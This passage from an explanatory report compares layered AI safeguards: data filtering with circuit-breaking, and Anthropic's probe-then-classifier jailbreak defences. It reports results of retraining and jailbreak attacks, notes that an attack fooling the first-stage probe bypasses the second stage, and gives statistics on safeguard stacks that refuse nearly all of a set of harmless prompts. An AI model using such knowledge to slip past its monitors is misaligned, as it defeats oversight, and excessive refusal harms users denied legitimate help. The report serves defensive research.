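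Randomness in the attack probably explains much of the remaining gap, which Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute to interactions between the safeguards. If two runs each succeed 74% of the time and their outcomes have a correlation (φ) of 0.62, both will succeed on only about 67% of requests, even with no safeguard present. Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted the same figure for the two probes, which together let through 75%.

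Interactions between safeguards clearly increase false refusals. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60 of the 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one of them. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. Few companies could use this stack, because it also refused 398 of 400 prompts (99.5%) in another harmless set, designed to reveal excessive refusals. The model without safeguards refused 16% of that set.

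### Filtered training data and circuit-breaking

A more successful combination protects models whose weights are public. Anyone can retrain such a model, so its developer can't rely on outside filters. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) combined two protections that work inside the model. They removed documents about potentially dangerous biology from the training data, so the model never learned the material. They then used circuit-breaking, which retrains a finished model so that its internal processing breaks down on harmful topics.

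The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. In the strictest version, a keyword search removed 8% to 9% of the documents. In another, a classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the training computation, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. Retraining had usually undone earlier protections within a few hundred steps. The 300 million tokens are only about 0.05% of the models' original training data, so a better-resourced attacker might get further.

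Each method covers a weakness of the other. A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt, and circuit-breaking largely prevented this. Circuit-breaking alone quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues retrained the model, even on harmless encyclopedia text, but the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge. Combining the two also worked better than filtering alone against attacks that put example questions and answers in the prompt or altered the model's internal activity.

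No model resisted an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the information in the prompt. Adding a third protection, training on deliberately false biology documents, had no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology tests. Those tests measure factual knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to carry one out. Because the original multiple-choice test was easy to game (always picking the longest answer scored 46%), the researchers used stricter versions.

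### Anthropic's layered classifiers

In January 2026, Anthropic reported on its own layered safeguards in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer.

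This arrangement saves computation, but an attack that fools the probe never reaches the second classifier. The first stage therefore has to be sensitive, which is acceptable because a false alarm only leads to another check. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also uses two stages, but that its first stage looks for sensitive topics instead of jailbreaks.

The study compared four systems by paying people to look for jailbreaks. An attack counted as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. Compute use is given relative to the previous generation of classifiers.

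| System | Computing cost | Serious attacks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate checks of prompt and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

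In a December 2025 trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the last system refused 0.05% of requests. Anthropic's first published version had refused 0.38% and added 23% to computing costs. These refusal rates can't be compared with the 83% for the seven-safeguard stack, because most ordinary traffic has nothing to do with weapons. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did.

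There is also some evidence that the layers fail differently. On about 7,000 stored conversations from earlier jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores correlated with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. However, the researchers chose the weights for each combination on the same conversations they used to test it, which may make the results look slightly better than they are.

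These findings are consistent with the failure of the probes around Vicuna-7B. Anthropic's probe reads every layer of the model, and using fewer layers made it less accurate. The attack on Vicuna-7B could also check each candidate prompt against the probe directly, which is much harder to do through an online service.

The reductions in computation and refusals are clearer than the gain in security. With only one serious attack found, the newest system's true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.028 per thousand queries, above the 0.019 measured for the previous generation. In 1,700 hours, nobody found a jailbreak that made the newest system answer all eight questions in detail. The paid testers had also found none for the system with a small and a larger classifier, but experts outside that programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.
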